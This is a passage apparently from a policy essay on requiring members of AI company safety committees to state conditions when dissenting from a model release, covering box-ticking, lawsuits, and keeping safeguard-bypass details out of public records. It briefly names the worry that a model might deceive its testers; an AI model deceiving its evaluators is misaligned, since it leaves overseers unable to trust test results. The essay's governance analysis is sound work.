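Some members might dissent only to protect themselves. Chinese directors had reason to, because regulators penalized dissenters less often. The legal benefit is smaller in Delaware, but a member might still want to look prudent if something goes wrong. Requiring dissenters to state a condition makes this harder, because "I have concerns" would not trigger the duty to respond. If the condition is useful, the member's motive hardly matters. Some serious worries, such as whether a model is deceiving its testers, are hard to measure, so the condition could be a specific experiment or an outside opinion rather than a number.

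Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The FDA's guidance lists missing minutes and vote counts among the failures of boards that have had to keep both for decades. A company could also fill in every line of the model record with stock phrases. Limiting the duty to a few important decisions would help, as would having an outside reviewer compare a sample of records with the test reports and interview the members. Anthropic's regular outside check on whether it followed its safety policy could include dissents. Even with these measures, a majority that has made up its mind can write a careful answer to a dissent without reconsidering its decision.

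Company lawyers will warn that the record invites lawsuits. Stockholders have difficulty using such documents against directors, and a prompt, reasoned answer is good evidence that the majority took the objection seriously. The greater risk is lawsuits from people the model harms. They would sue the company itself, which the business judgment rule would not protect. If attackers used Heron 3 to shut down a hospital, Rivera's dissent would be strong evidence against the company.

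That prospect might lead a company to test for longer, but it might also lead the chair to discourage written objections. Lawmakers could reduce that discouragement by stating that a dissent is not in itself an admission that the release was unsafe. The EU code already takes this approach to reports of serious incidents. Lawmakers should not completely bar courts from seeing the record, because a company that ignored a specific and accurate warning should have to answer for it.

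Leaks are a serious concern because a good dissent may explain how to defeat a safeguard. The model record avoids this by giving success rates without describing the method that worked. Technical details can stay in the safeguards report, which fewer people need to read. If an objection would make no sense without them, the committee could put it in a restricted annex that directors and officials read on the company's premises. The public version would then state only that a member objected on security grounds.
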